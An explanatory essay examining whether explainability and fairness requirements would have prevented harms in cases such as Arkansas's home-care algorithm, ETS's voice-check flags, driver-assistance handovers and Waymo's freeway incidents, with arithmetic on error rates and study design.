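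A newer paper, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to identify causes. The researchers asked workers what traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, such as being explainable rather than fast. They then used the language model GPT-5 to judge, from news reports of 214 workplace incidents, whether each system had the opposite trait and whether the incident would have happened without it.

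In seven of the ten human resources incidents that involved analysing employment data, the system decided quickly but gave no explanation when staff wanted one. One was Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers, which dismissed people largely for lateness without allowing for traffic. The researchers found no incidents caused by a system that was explainable when workers wanted a fast one.

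This is weak evidence that missing explanations contribute to harm. Two researchers checked a sample of GPT-5's judgements and mostly agreed with them, which shows that it read the news reports sensibly, but those reports rarely contain enough detail to establish what would have happened with a different system. If Amazon had told a driver that it was dismissing him for lateness, he would still have lost his job unless someone had the time and authority to consider the traffic. Across all sectors, the most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers needed a "precise" one, which is closer to a lack of accuracy than of explanation.

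Single cases can be more informative than totals, because one can ask at what point a requirement would have made a difference.

### Home care in Arkansas

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed people with an electronic tool but could decide for themselves how many hours of care to award, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Under the new system, a nurse asked each person 286 questions and an algorithm sorted people into levels of need. Each level had a standard number of hours, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The system's faults became known only through a lawsuit.

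An explainability requirement could well have helped before launch. If the state had shown doctors and nurses a list of everything that affected a person's hours, someone would probably have noticed that cerebral palsy and diabetes were missing, much as doctors explained the odd asthma rule in the pneumonia project. They would have needed only the rules themselves, not a post-hoc explanation.

It could also have helped after launch. A letter listing the conditions the algorithm had counted would have shown a woman with cerebral palsy that hers was missing. A general statement that the algorithm had assessed her needs would not have revealed the omission.

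A fairness requirement would have helped only if it covered the right groups. Comparing hours by diagnosis would probably have exposed the fault, but comparing them by race or sex might have shown nothing unusual.

The state could also have found the problem without explaining anything. It could have run the algorithm for a few months while nurses kept setting the hours, then looked into the largest disagreements. This would have worked even if nobody knew what to look for. According to the AI Incident Database entry, small changes in the answers also reportedly produced very different results. The state could have discovered this by having two nurses assess the same person.

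Even in this well-documented case, the number of people harmed is unclear. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were on the programme, so Hoffmann's figure of more than 19% would mean over 1,500 wrong calculations. The Markup (2020) reported that the errors reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Both could be right, since a wrong calculation need not reduce someone's hours.

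### A voice check that flagged nearly everyone

The testing company ETS used its voice check on English tests for three years, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. Hoffmann adds that staff either invalidated each flagged test or classified it as questionable, so they apparently cleared nobody. The British government cancelled visas and began deporting people based on these results.

The flag rate alone was enough to show that something was wrong. Let c be the share of recordings in which someone really had cheated. Even if the software caught every cheat, the share of honest test-takers it flagged must have been at least

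(0.97 − c) / (1 − c)

The software flagged at least 94% of honest test-takers if half of all test-takers cheated, and at least 85% if 80% cheated. Reviewers could therefore learn almost nothing from a flag, and a supervisor could have discovered this by counting flags for a week.

Explanations of individual matches would probably not have helped. A reviewer who hears one recording at a time can't see that the software is flagging nearly all of them. The experiments on operators also suggest that an explanation might have made each match more convincing. Hoffmann notes that explanations have worsened people's biases in some studies.

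A fairness test could easily have missed the fault too. The software flagged 97% of all recordings, so the flag rates of two equally large groups could differ by at most 6 percentage points (100% and 94%). The software would therefore have passed a rule that allowed a gap of up to 10 points.

A better test would have used recordings of speakers whose identity ETS had confirmed. ETS could also have mixed some of these recordings in with the flagged ones to measure how often its reviewers cleared an innocent person.

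### Less than a second to take over

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while the driver watches the road. Hoffmann describes a US government investigation that found many crashes in which the system returned control to the driver less than one second before impact.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second and needs about 48 metres to stop under hard braking. If a stationary obstacle were one second ahead, even a driver who braked instantly would hit it at around 65 km/h. Reading an explanation on the dashboard would only delay the braking.

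Telling drivers before the journey where the system is likely to fail might help if they then avoided using it there. But the investigators blamed many crashes on complacency. People are bad at monitoring a system that nearly always works, and knowing its limits does not make them much better at it. Fairness testing can help with other driving problems, such as finding that a car fails to detect children, but it would not have made the handover earlier.

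The more obvious remedies are changes to the design of the car, which could check whether the driver is paying attention, warn her much sooner, and slow to a stop if she does not respond. Investigators also need a record of the seconds before the crash, because data showing only who had control at the moment of impact would lead them to blame the driver.

### Does contesting a decision prevent a repeat?

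When someone wins an appeal, the organisation corrects that person's case. The fault remains unless the organisation also repairs the system and reviews the decisions about people who never complained.

The Arkansas lawsuit went further than most appeals because it took the faulty algorithm out of use. The Markup reported that without the lawsuit, recipients had little opportunity to challenge the algorithm's decisions. The Associated Press reported that the judge's May 2018 order faulted the state for not giving adequate public notice and barred the algorithm only until the state had properly adopted rules for it. The order did not rest on the medical errors, so in principle the state could have brought back the same formula once it had followed the proper procedure.

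The state adopted a different system instead. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, describes the replacement as less complex but still algorithmic. The old system had cut people's hours, while the new one found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although the lawyers say they had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

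Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments* reports somewhat different figures, provided by the state, which had denied care to 17% of 2,431 existing recipients and 33% of 1,207 new applicants. A denial is not necessarily a mistake, so these numbers can't show whether the new system made more errors than the old one, but they do show that a successful challenge to one algorithm left open whether the next would be safe.

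Statistics on appeals are also easy to misread. Some American insurers have used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital. Critics say it has a 90% error rate, but ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that this is the share of appeals that patients won. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine win, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from nine to 999. Reviewing a random sample of all 1,000 would narrow this range and reveal mistakes affecting people too ill or too poor to appeal.

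According to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, law professor Jennifer Oliva wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use such software, rather than depend on appeals.

These cases show that challenges can expose serious faults, but not how much explanations contribute, because none of them included a comparison between people who received an explanation and people who did not. Explainability requirements are meant to let people learn how a system works before they challenge it, but in Arkansas people had to sue before they could learn how the algorithm worked.

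### Finding out why a system failed

An explanation of an accident can be true without showing an investigator how to prevent the next one. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show why in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, using a simulated car that crashes on a track with several obstacles.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash when all the others are gone. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. In the paper's example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. But removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two could not have caused it without other obstacles.

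An investigator who had only the sufficient explanation might deal with obstacle 3 and think the problem was solved. The method for finding necessary explanations did well in two driving simulators. In the simpler one, it always found a similar scene in which the car did not crash. Random changes did too, but the method's scenes were usually much closer to the original. In the more realistic simulator, the method succeeded more often than random changes or an earlier method.

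Finding one explanation took between 52 and 2,305 simulated runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. Investigators could do this after a real crash only if they had a simulator that reproduced the crash. The experiments changed only the scene, and nobody retrained the car's software to check whether it then crashed less often.

Waymo's recent history shows how hard it can be to prevent a known failure from recurring. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near San Francisco. This is a reason to check a repair in use before treating the problem as solved, but it doesn't test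 whether explanations help, because the article doesn't say how Waymo had investigated the earlier cases.

Incident databases can't yet show which repairs work. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to search news reports on 9,705 incident entries for responses to the incidents, and it found at least one response for about 71% of the entries. These included apologies, lawsuits, denials and switching off a feature. The researchers didn't check whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether they reduced harm. Many engineering repairs also never become public.

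### How safety engineers would approach the problem

Running an algorithm alongside nurses, counting flags and making a car stop by itself are ordinary safety engineering. Engineers test a system in real conditions, give it a safe fallback, add redundant parts and monitor it in use. These measures can work even when nobody understands why the system fails.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two judge. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of a system's errors. Both will miss only 4% if they judge independently, but still 20% if the second always follows the first. ETS had two reviewers, but both knew from the start that the software had flagged the recording. Giving them the same persuasive explanation could have made their judgements even less independent.

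The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use, instead of leaving safety to investigations after accidents. It notes that medical software often only advises a practitioner, who remains responsible for the patient. The expert committee behind the report sees this as at odds with the usual approach to safety-critical systems, which should be safe without relying on someone to step in. Explanations for operators also rely on someone to step in.

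Explanations are still useful in safety engineering because, once monitoring shows that a system has started to fail, they can help engineers find out why. Fairness measurement fits in even more easily, because reporting error rates for each group is a form of monitoring. It can reveal harm to a small group that an average would hide.

The argument from Waymo's safety figures doesn't require explaining the car's decisions. Sataua gives the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

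TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo would have about 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers about 203. The study and Waymo's analysis cover different distances and may count different kinds of crash, so their percentages need not match.

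However, an average can hide a specific danger. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited the construction closure and another case in which a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It had offered passengers freeway trips in California only since November 2025, so its overall record may be weak evidence about freeways. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so it is hard to draw conclusions from older miles.

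Measuring very rare harms takes even more data. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was lower.

Most systems covered by explainability and fairness requirements don't have records like Waymo's. A crash is usually obvious, cars record their mileage, and their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. A wrongly refused loan may never be discovered, and the bank may not know how many good applicants its loan officers used to turn away.

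### Comparing harm before and after a requirement

None of these incident studies compares accidents before and after a requirement took effect, which would be the most direct evidence. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues come closest. They found that incidents involving fast, unexplained systems had declined over the years, and they suggest that progress in explanation methods may be the reason. But the decline is in these incidents' share of each year's cases. After 2022, language models that made things up caused many new incidents, which would reduce the share of other kinds even if their number stayed the same. The researchers also did not link the decline to any requirement.

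One obstacle to a better study is the small number of accidents. Suppose a country records 20 accidents a year from one kind of system, and a new rule prevents a fifth of them. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 350 accidents from before the rule and 280 from after it to detect the change reliably. Collecting the first 350 would take more than 17 years, and the systems would be very different by then.

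Researchers also need a comparison group, because accident rates may fall for other reasons. Suppose the rate falls from 10 to 7 per 100,000 decisions at companies that have to follow the rule, and from 10 to 8 at similar companies that do not. Researchers could then attribute only one of the three avoided accidents to the rule. When a law takes effect across a whole country on the same day, there may be no similar companies without the rule.

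Requirements also tend to arrive together, as the AI Act's will, so even a well-designed comparison would measure the effect of the whole package.

Complaints outnumber recorded accidents but are harder to interpret. They might rise because an explainability requirement is working, since a good explanation helps people see what to complain about. They might also fall because people accepted a wrong decision that came with a convincing explanation.

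A regulator could avoid most of these problems by choosing half of a country's lenders at random to start giving detailed explanations a year before the rest. Reviewers could re-examine a random sample of refusals from each half, without waiting for complaints. To detect a fall in wrong refusals from 10% to 8%, they would need about 3,200 refusals from each half, and more if error rates varied a lot between lenders. The reviewers could find refusals based on wrong facts or faulty calculations, but they could not tell which of the other refused applicants would have repaid.
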